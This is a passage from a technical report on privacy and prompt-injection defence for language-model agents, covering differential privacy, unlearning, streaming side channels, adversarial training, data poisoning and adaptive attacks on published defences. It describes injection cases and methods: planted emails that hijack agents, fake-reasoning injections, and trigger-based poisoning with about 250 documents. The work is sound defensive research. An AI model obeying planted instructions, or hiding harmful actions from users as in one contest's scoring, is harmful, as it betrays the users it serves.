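| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Supported claims, AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The comparison with Gemma 3 isn't perfect, because VaultGemma and Gemma 3 had different training data. Gemma 2 2B, which shared VaultGemma's data but is twice as large, scored about the same as Gemma 3 on the articles. The most discouraging result is for science articles, on which VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, a model released in 2019, before any of those articles existed.

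Private fine-tuning reduced performance less. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data. On AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it learned nothing measurable about those topics, though it retained its existing knowledge.

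Differential privacy is supposed to stop a model from learning rare facts, since a rare fact may be somebody's secret. Ramesh and colleagues found that the model made up false facts instead of leaving the rare ones out. In a smaller experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it didn't learn the fact even then. VaultGemma clearly learned some facts at ε = 2 with far more data, so these thresholds don't transfer to large training runs. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model with differential privacy on a few thousand records should expect it to have trouble learning facts that appear in only two of them.

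*LLM-CEG* is more favorable, concluding that private training improved the model as well as protecting the data. It measured quality by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. Ramesh and colleagues found that their private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still got more facts wrong. A developer who checks only perplexity could therefore miss a loss of factual accuracy.

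### A record, a document or a person

An ε means little unless the developer says what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, a little under 800 words. A long document may fill several sequences, each with its own guarantee. Google also included some documents in the training mixture more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate records.

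Each additional copy of a text weakens the protection. By the simplest rule, a text that appears k times has k times the ε. VaultGemma's bound at 1% false positives is 7.4% for a sequence that appears once. The bound rises to about 55% with two copies (ε = 4) and exceeds 100% with three (ε = 6). More careful accounting may give lower figures, but the proof offers very little to a person whose phone number is on fifty web pages. Google's extraction test is better evidence for that person, although it tested for 50-token passages, not individual phone numbers.

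Knolle and colleagues trained some of their medical models with a privacy guarantee for each record at ε = 1. Many patients had contributed several records, and for some of them the attack's success exceeded the limit for a single record. The proof was correct, but it covered each X-ray separately, not all of a patient's X-rays together. They say that accounting for privacy loss by patient would fix this.

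Hospitals can do that because they know which records belong to whom. A developer that collects text from the web usually doesn't. Protecting all of a person's records also takes more noise, which makes the model worse. A guarantee for all the text one person wrote would not cover what other people wrote about them. For a company's email, the most sensible unit to protect may be one employee's mailbox, but a customer who wrote to twelve employees would appear in twelve mailboxes.

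### Unlearning

People sometimes ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Retraining from scratch without the data would work, but it's very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Developers usually test these methods by asking the model questions about the deleted material and checking that it can't answer them.

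That test is too easy to pass. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, asked models for the same information in different languages and scripts, and found that how much the models had forgotten varied substantially. If a model still reveals a person's address in another language, the address has not been forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that rewording or role-play can also recover facts, and *REBEL* (2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks that recovered knowledge which standard tests had counted as forgotten.

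An attacker who can train the model further has an even better chance. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested this on versions of four models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous technical knowledge. Sixteen of these versions regained more than five percentage points of accuracy. On three of the models, the versions made with the methods that had looked best before the attack regained the most accuracy. The researchers note that in one case the extra training partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken, so not all of the gain was recovered knowledge. Hazardous knowledge is also spread over many documents, so the results may differ for one person's details.

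Unlearning may still be worth doing for a chatbot that keeps mentioning someone's old address. But it doesn't justify telling that person their data is gone, especially if the company has published the model's weights, since anyone can then retrain it.

### Data the model is reading

Data in the model's input needs its own controls, such as permissions on the document store and information-flow labels. Auditors can also use planted markers to test whether this data leaks. *ContextLeak* (2025) presents a method that plants a marker among the private examples in a model's prompt and checks whether the answers reveal it.

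*ContextLeak* audits some defences that apply differential privacy to the input. They divide the private examples into groups, get an answer based on each group, and add noise to the vote among those answers. This works when the answer should depend on many records, as when past support tickets help to sort a new one. It can't work for a summary of one contract, because the summary has to depend on that contract.

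Data can also leak on its way to the user. Chatbots often send each token (a word or word fragment) as soon as the model produces it, and encryption hides the text but not the size of each message. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) explains that this size revealed the number of characters in the token. Some services sent the whole reply so far each time, but an eavesdropper could still find each token's length by subtracting each message's size from the next one's. From the list of lengths, an attacker can try to guess the reply and often the question behind it. This is the attack on encrypted chats that Microsoft's red team cited, and no change to the model would fix it.

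*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that padding every token to the same size with meaningless data may not be enough to fix the leak. Some services speed up their models by guessing several tokens ahead, so a message may carry one token or several, and its size still reveals how many. Padding every message to the largest possible size would stop this attack but could increase traffic more than 200-fold. *NetEcho* (2025) describes similar clues in real services, where the timing of messages can show which tokens were sent together.

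A service could send the complete reply in one message, which hides the individual tokens but makes the user wait. The reply's total length can still reveal information. *Time Will Tell* (2024) tested whether an attacker could infer a model's classification of a text from how long the model took to explain it. When the model was asked for 60-word explanations, the attack's success fell to 61.9% with GPT-4o but rose slightly, to 80.3%, with Gemma 2 9B. Instructing the model doesn't reliably hide the length, so the service itself would have to pad or delay the reply.

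## Experiments on training models to resist attacks

Permission limits and privacy controls reduce the harm a prompt injection can do, but they don't make the model harder to fool. Adversarial training is meant to do that. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 report large drops in attack success, even against some attacks that weren't used in training. But training on more attacks doesn't reliably make a model safer, and crude training methods can make an agent much worse at its job.

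### From a finding to a training example

Suppose a red team has shown that hidden instructions can make an email assistant forward a confidential contract. The developer can turn that finding into training data in four steps:

1. Collect many successful attacks, because a single example may teach the model only to avoid that example. Each record includes the user's request, the attacker's goal and the planted text.
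2. Pair each attack with the correct behaviour. One way to get it is to run the same request on the same emails without the planted text, and record what the assistant does.
3. Retrain the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary requests that contain no attack, so that it doesn't learn to distrust every email.
4. Test the new model on tasks and attacks that were absent from the training set.

The second step is harder for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but a hostile email may also contain a meeting time that an honest user needs, so the model has to ignore one part of the email and use the rest. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that stops work as soon as it suspects an attack blocks the attack but fails the user.

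Microsoft repeated a similar process over several rounds in its break-fix cycles on the Phi-3 models. In newer projects, a model writes most of the attacks because people can't write nearly enough of them.

### Imitation, preference and reward

Developers also have to choose what the model should learn from each example. The simplest choice is to have it imitate the correct behaviour, as in *StruQ* (2024). StruQ's software uses special markers to put the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate sections. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't fake the start of a new section. The model then trains on examples in which the data section contains a planted instruction and the target answer ignores it.

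For an agent, imitation means making the correct actions more probable even after the agent has read the attack. If x′ is everything the agent has read, including the planted text, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions it took when there was no attack, training reduces

loss = −[log P(a₁ | x′) + log P(a₂ | x′) + …].

The loss would be zero if the agent were certain to take exactly those actions. The method's weakness is that the recording shows only one path through the task, so an agent that strays from it gets no feedback on how to recover.

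*SecAlign* (2024) adds an example of what not to do. It keeps StruQ's markers and filter, but for each attacked input x it supplies two answers: a good one, g, which does what the user asked, and a bad one, b, which does what the attacker asked. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, it trains on these pairs with a standard method, Direct Preference Optimization. That method reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(g | x) / P₀(g | x)) − log(P(b | x) / P₀(b | x))]).

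P₀ is the model before this training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely, relative to the bad one, than it was under P₀. Unlike imitation, this loss directly penalizes the model for obeying the attacker.

Early results looked excellent, but later tests were much less favorable. Optimized attacks, in which a program searches for the wording that best fools a particular model, broke an undefended model in 89% and 97% of cases in two tests. *SecAlign* reports that such attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against its defense as against StruQ. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested the published models on more varied tasks, and optimized attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ and 72% against SecAlign on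 one of the benchmarks. The StruQ model's answers had also become worse, winning only 36.42% of head-to-head comparisons with the original model's.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a recorded answer. The agent tries the task itself, and software scores the result:

| User's task | Attacker's task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Not done | 1 |
| Done | Done | 0 |
| Not done | Not done | 0 |
| Not done | Done | 0 |

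A common version has the agent try each task several times and scores each attempt against the group. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of six attempts earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, those two score about +1.41 and the other four about −0.71. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful attempts. If all six attempts fail, their rewards are identical, so the agent learns nothing from that task.

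Because the agent learns from its own attempts, it gets feedback on mistakes that don't appear in any recording. One drawback, shown in the table, is that an agent that ignored the attack but gave up before finishing gets the same score, zero, as one that sent the contract to a stranger, although the two need opposite corrections.

### A larger haul of attacks

He et al. tested whether the attack tool that succeeds most often also supplies the best training data. They used two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections, and rewards the model when an injection hijacks the agent, meaning the agent carries out the attacker's task.

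The researchers ran both tools against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn, and saved every successful injection. Then they trained each model on each tool's saved injections, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning.

The test of the trained models used 40 tasks from AgentDojo, ten from each of its four simulated settings, and three attacks that neither tool had supplied. One attack is a pre-written text that imitates the formatting of a chat. The other two are automated searches in which a second model rewrites the injection up to about 250 times per task. Each trained model's score is the share of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked it.

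On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections, the most effective attack still hijacked the agent on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The last column below shows results for PIPETTE's own attack tool, which the researchers built in response to this result.

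| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only one of those differences is large. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points. The gap for Qwen3-4B under reinforcement learning is eight tasks, and the other gaps are one or two. Even the eight-task gap could be partly luck, so the experiment doesn't show that training on more successful attacks makes a model less safe. PISmith broke 198 more practice tasks than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but this gave the defender no dependable benefit.

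The rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The researchers picked these 40 because pre-written attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B on them. That makes them a stress test for Qwen3-4B but not necessarily for Llama. The stronger of the two searches hijacked the original Llama model on only 17.5% of them, so it isn't clear that reinforcement learning on either older tool's attacks made Llama any safer. (The comparison is rough, because the pre-written attack may account for the 25.0% and 27.5% in the table.)

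### The same strategy in different words

He and colleagues suspected that the tools were finding a few strategies and rewording them. Rewarding an attacking model for every success does not push it to find a second strategy once the first one works. One common strategy is to claim that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Training an agent on thousands of versions of that claim may fix only one of its weaknesses.

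The designers of both tools had tried to prevent repetition. RL-Hammer's designers tested rewards for injections that differ from one another in wording or overall meaning, and PISmith encourages less predictable word choices. The hard part is defining what counts as different, because RL-Hammer's attacking model could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Rewarding variety goes back at least to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which OpenAI rewarded an attacking model for attacks unlike its past ones.

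To compare strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues had a model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They converted each description into a vector x, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. A program then searched for 32 basic strategies, the columns of a matrix D, that could be combined a few at a time to rebuild all the descriptions. For a new attack, it looks for the mixture γ that minimizes

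½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the mixture reproduces the description. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which favors mixtures of fewer strategies. Another model then reads the strategies with the largest weights and rates how fully they explain the attack. The researchers rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1.

If a tool keeps finding new strategies, the attacks it collects should get better at explaining attacks from other sources. RL-Hammer's score on the unseen chat-formatting attacks levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or gradually fell after the first two of nine checks, even though its collection kept growing.

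This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers had not compared the rating model's output with human ratings, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only reason the larger set failed to help.

### Paying for new strategies

PIPETTE's attack tool turns the same measurement into a reward. Besides the usual reward for success, the attacking model earns

bonus = success × (1 − explained),

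where success is 1 or 0 and "explained" is the rating above. A failed attack earns no bonus, so the model can't profit from nonsense. A successful attack that known strategies explain at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that they explain at 0.2 earns 0.8.

The software rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps. Once a new strategy is on the list, repeating it earns almost no bonus. The software keeps old strategies on the list because otherwise the attacking model could stop using one, wait until it was removed, and earn the bonus again.

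The tool broke 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama, more than either older tool. Its strategies also explained the unseen attacks much better, at about 0.60 and 0.77. Training on its attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings.

That is the best evidence so far for collecting varied attacks, but PIPETTE's tool also collected the most injections (8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama), so the effects of variety and quantity can't be separated. A cleaner experiment would train on equal numbers of attacks from each tool. PISmith also collected many attacks, and training on them gave poor results, which suggests that quantity alone isn't the explanation, but most of that evidence comes from one of the four settings.

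### Keeping the agent useful

Standard training made the agents worse at ordinary work. The table shows how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks each model completed when not under attack. Before this training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 and Llama completed 39.

| Attacks used in training | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, imitation | Llama, reinforcement learning | Llama, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
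| RL-Hammer's | 53 | 48 | 29 | 15 |
| PISmith's | 59 | 52 | 25 | 16 |
| PIPETTE's | 58 | 57 | 34 | 29 |

Imitation resisted attacks better in every setting of the earlier table, but it produced agents with lower utility in every setting here. Someone who looked only at attack success rates would choose imitation, yet with RL-Hammer's attacks it left the Llama agent with less than half its original ability to complete tasks. This is probably because imitation teaches the model to reject any text phrased as an instruction, including harmless text.

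PIPETTE's own training method tries to avoid this by having the agent write out two checks before each action. The agent checks what it has just read for any attempt to redirect it, and it confirms that the planned action serves the user's request. A judging model rewards the agent for doing these checks properly. Outside text may supply data for the user's goal, such as a price, but it can't authorize a new goal.

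Second, PIPETTE gives feedback on each token the agent writes instead of one score for the whole task. The developer knows where the planted text is during training, so the software can ask how likely the agent would have been to write the same token after two different hints. One hint identifies the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, and the other tells the agent to obey it. The token's score is

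log [P(token | told to ignore) / P(token | told to obey)].

If a token has a 60% chance after the first hint and a 10% chance after the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. A token that belongs to the attacker's task gets a negative score. The agent receives neither hint when it works for a real user.

With these additions, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 tasks and Llama completed 40, slightly more than before training. But most of the gain in security came from plain reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, which cut the success of the chat-formatting attack against Qwen3-4B from 46.19% to 3.57% of attacked tasks. The written checks brought that rate down to 2.38% and the token scores to 1.43%. The checks had a larger effect on task completion under attack, raising it from 45.48% to 56.90%.

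### Against a persistent search

He and colleagues then trained larger models with the full method and ran both searches against them on the same 40 tasks. The tree search builds only on its most promising rewrites, while the genetic search keeps a varied population of attacks and changes them over many generations. A search succeeds if any of its attempts hijacks the agent. In the table, SecOPD is a training method that teaches a model to act as it would have on clean data, and Meta-SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign.

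| Model | Added training | Tree search succeeds | Genetic search succeeds | User's task done under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
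| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

Under the genetic search, the number of hijacked tasks for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 37 to four, a drop far too large to be luck. This open model from OpenAI had already been trained in the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of instruction sources that Microsoft's red team recommends, but that training clearly wasn't enough here.

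PIPETTE also outperformed CaMeL, a permission-based design, across five pre-written attacks on Qwen3-4B. Average attack success was 0.48% with PIPETTE and 1.71% with CaMeL, and the model completed 57.86% of users' tasks under attack with PIPETTE, compared with 37.05% with CaMeL. But CaMeL's fixed plan comes with a guarantee, while PIPETTE's low attack success rate is a measurement that a better attack could raise.

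It is hard to say how much better an attack would have to be, because the model rewriting the injections had only 4 billion parameters and the searches used their standard prompts, without any advice on how PIPETTE works. The practice tasks also partly resembled the test, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. Both include tools for email and banking, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker. The user requests and attacks were new, but an agent in a real company would work in a less familiar setting.

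PIPETTE also runs only one round of attack and training. Its attack tool targets the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after the training. Repeating the cycle may be difficult, because if the hardened model resists nearly every attempt, all the attempts in a group score zero and the attacking model has nothing to learn from.

### OpenAI's browser and the loop behind it

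OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that resembles the academic one but ends in a product update. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which tests each draft injection in a simulator. The simulator returns all of the browser agent's actions and its private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see.

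In one example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company also used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

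The update shows that a company can carry out this kind of repair, but the announcement gives no success rates from before or after it, so how much the repair helped is unknown. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised users to limit the agent's permissions by keeping it logged out of websites whenever the task allows.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI published much more about its next attacking model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it by self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. In each round, the software picks an ordinary task and a place where an outsider could have planted text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red can edit only that text. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits its best one. It gets a reward if the attack works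 and a real outsider could have carried it out. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training run as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 products. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

GPT-Red's developers ran into the same problem as He and colleagues. When early versions of GPT-Red faced a single defender, they often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that were strong against different attacks made GPT-Red look for each one's weakness. Training the attacker against defenders that didn't learn also produced less varied attacks, which worked less well on unfamiliar models. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) gives a similar reason for training both sides together, which is that each overfits to the other's flaws when trained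 in isolation. He and colleagues' diagnosis is more believable because two research groups with very different budgets saw the same narrowing.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. For a hard test, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half back. They also excluded some whole types of task, including all work by coding agents. The results depend a great deal on the test:

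- Early versions of GPT-Red discovered that a model may obey planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks in one benchmark, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
- On the attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept back, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89%. Some errors in scoring may make these figures look worse than they should.
- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a public contest in 2025, apart from one that the software had scored wrongly.
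- In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the public announcement, the most flattering figure is for direct injections written by GPT-Red, which succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol just 0.05% of the time.

The last figure is the least relevant to an email assistant because it measures direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions. The EchoLeak attacker had to hide instructions in a message. The test also used the same attacking model that supplied the training data. The attacks that OpenAI held out of training better indicate how well the training works against new kinds of attack, and in the worst of those tests nearly half still succeeded.

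GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. In the same kind of test against GPT-5.6, its success rate averaged over attempts was below 4%. This can't be compared directly with the 84%, because the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red could break GPT-5.6 may be much higher than its average success rate.

Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since a newer model differs in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a smaller model in the GPT-5 series. They trained it against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned during training. Training against the attacker that learned made the model most robust, and did so fastest. The experiment concerned direct injections, but it is better evidence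 of cause and effect than the product comparison.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested the model for unnecessary refusals, but the announcement gives no numbers for either. PIPETTE's results make the claim about capabilities plausible, because the better training method there also caused little or no loss of utility.

GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's gains may be smaller in those areas. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent, from the firm Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

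### Google and Anthropic

Google used a similar method for Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly probes Gemini's defences, because finding weaknesses by hand is slow. According to SecurityWeek, Google fine-tuned the model to ignore instructions to steal sensitive information, using a large set of realistic scenarios in which the system had planted them. Google says people inside and outside the company also continually search for new attacks on Workspace, its office software, where Gemini also reads users' email.

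Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more resilient than its predecessor, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of 13 models in a contest later that year. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on the models in three weeks, and 8,648 of the attempts worked. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't show that the extra training failed, because the model might have done worse without it.

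Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train its models to resist attacks, according to Wallace and colleagues, who cite its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the contest compared finished products, so the results don't show how much of Claude's advantage came from that training. The contest's success rates also look low partly because an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

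Google's newer red-teaming system, used on Gemini 4, rewards new manipulation techniques, according to *AutoPI* (2026). But Google hasn't published how it divides attacks into techniques or how many the system covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reward produces new strategies or just new wording, the weakness of the older tools in He and colleagues' experiment.

### Poisoned training data

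Training can also introduce a weakness if an attacker writes some of the data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples that teach a model to misbehave, often only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Many researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.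 When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, chosen because it is easy to measure. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to do something subtle, such as leaking files on command. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which may be harder than writing them.

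A developer can't rely on a large volume of clean data for protection, and a spot check won't help much either. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. It makes more sense to check where data comes from, who could have changed it and whether it has changed since the last check. Ordinary tests after training may also miss the problem, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

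Adversarial training needs the same care, because its data consists of attacks. OpenAI says it feeds techniques used by real attackers into its training loop. If a developer trained on the attackers' own text, an attacker could submit text designed to end up in the training set. It is safer to have an internal model write new examples of the technique, and to take the correct behaviour from a run that no outsider could have influenced.

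## Testing fixes against attackers who adapt

The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Real attackers can study the finished defence and keep trying until something works. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

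### Why old attacks make an easy test

Suppose a red team finds 50 emails that make an assistant forward confidential files. The developer retrains the assistant and sends it the same 50 emails, and none of them works. But the red team found those emails by looking for weaknesses in the old version, and nobody has yet looked for emails that fool the new one.

In the October study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this matters more in security than in most uses of machine learning. A program that reads handwriting can cope with new writers because their letters mostly resemble the ones it learned from, but an attacker looks for inputs unlike anything the developer prepared for.

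AgentDojo's stock attacks reportedly succeeded on 2% of attacked tasks against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. When Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search for new attacks, it succeeded on 96%. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the stock attacks never worked, but the search succeeded on 75% of tasks.

Old attacks are still worth keeping because an update can bring back an old weakness. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

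### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences using automated searches, attacker models that learn from their failures, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more against all three |
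| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case against Data Sentinel; 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

In the AgentDojo tests, these rates are the share of attacked tasks for which the search found a working attack within 800 attempts. Any single attempt was much less likely to work. The researchers checked the successes by hand because an automated attacker sometimes got a high score by exploiting the scoring system.

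The study assumes an attacker with a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence works and left the resources needed to break it for later research. They also warn that the rates may not be comparable across defences, because they mostly kept each defence's original test. To beat StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make a model produce a set phrase, whereas in AgentDojo it had to make an agent carry out an action.

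Real attackers may have less computing power, but many of these attacks didn't need much. When the AgentDojo search succeeded, the median number of attempts ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a November 2026 study of agents that use websites, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues let their attacker revise each hostile page for at most ten rounds. Its attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent and defence. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent finished the attacker's task, such as downloading a file, and not if it merely reached the attacker's page.

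Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants beat all 40 challenges. Contestants and the automated search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best contestant who tried all 29 scenarios beat 75% of them.

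The study left out CaMeL and other designs with fixed plans, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues add that these designs suit only some tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement, whether agent or detector, but not against fixed plans.

### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt independently has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

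1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Testers could therefore correctly report this system's attack success rate as either 1%, the share of attempts that succeed, or 63%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

In public contests, attackers often break a system even though most of their attempts fail. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk about Gray Swan's contests, reports that contestants broke every agent but needed about 25 chats for each violation. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on any model, yet contestants beat the challenge.

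Real attempts are rarely independent, however. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its attacking model, which later supplied some of the training data for the PIPETTE experiments. Against GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo, a single attempt succeeded 24% of the time, and ten attempts broke 38% of the attacked tasks. Ten independent attempts at 24% would have broken about 94%.

Anthropic's models have also faced repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

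| Target | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, PISmith | 24% | 38% after 10 | 94% |
| GPT-5-nano, PISmith with wider training | 52% | 75% after 10 | 99.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, PISmith, text tasks | 87% | 100% after 10 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |

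The predictions are too high mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If 63% of attempts succeeded on 38% of the tasks and none succeeded on the rest, the average success rate would be 24%. Ten attempts at each task would still break only 38% of the tasks, as PISmith did.

The other 62% of tasks may still be vulnerable. Yin and colleagues first trained PISmith on office tasks only. When they added tasks from a second test bed to its training, it broke 75% of the tasks in the same benchmark with ten attempts. A plateau may therefore reflect the limits of one attacker rather than the strength of the defence.

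### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a repaired assistant resists all 40 attacks in a test. If the true success rate of such attacks were p, the chance of 40 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

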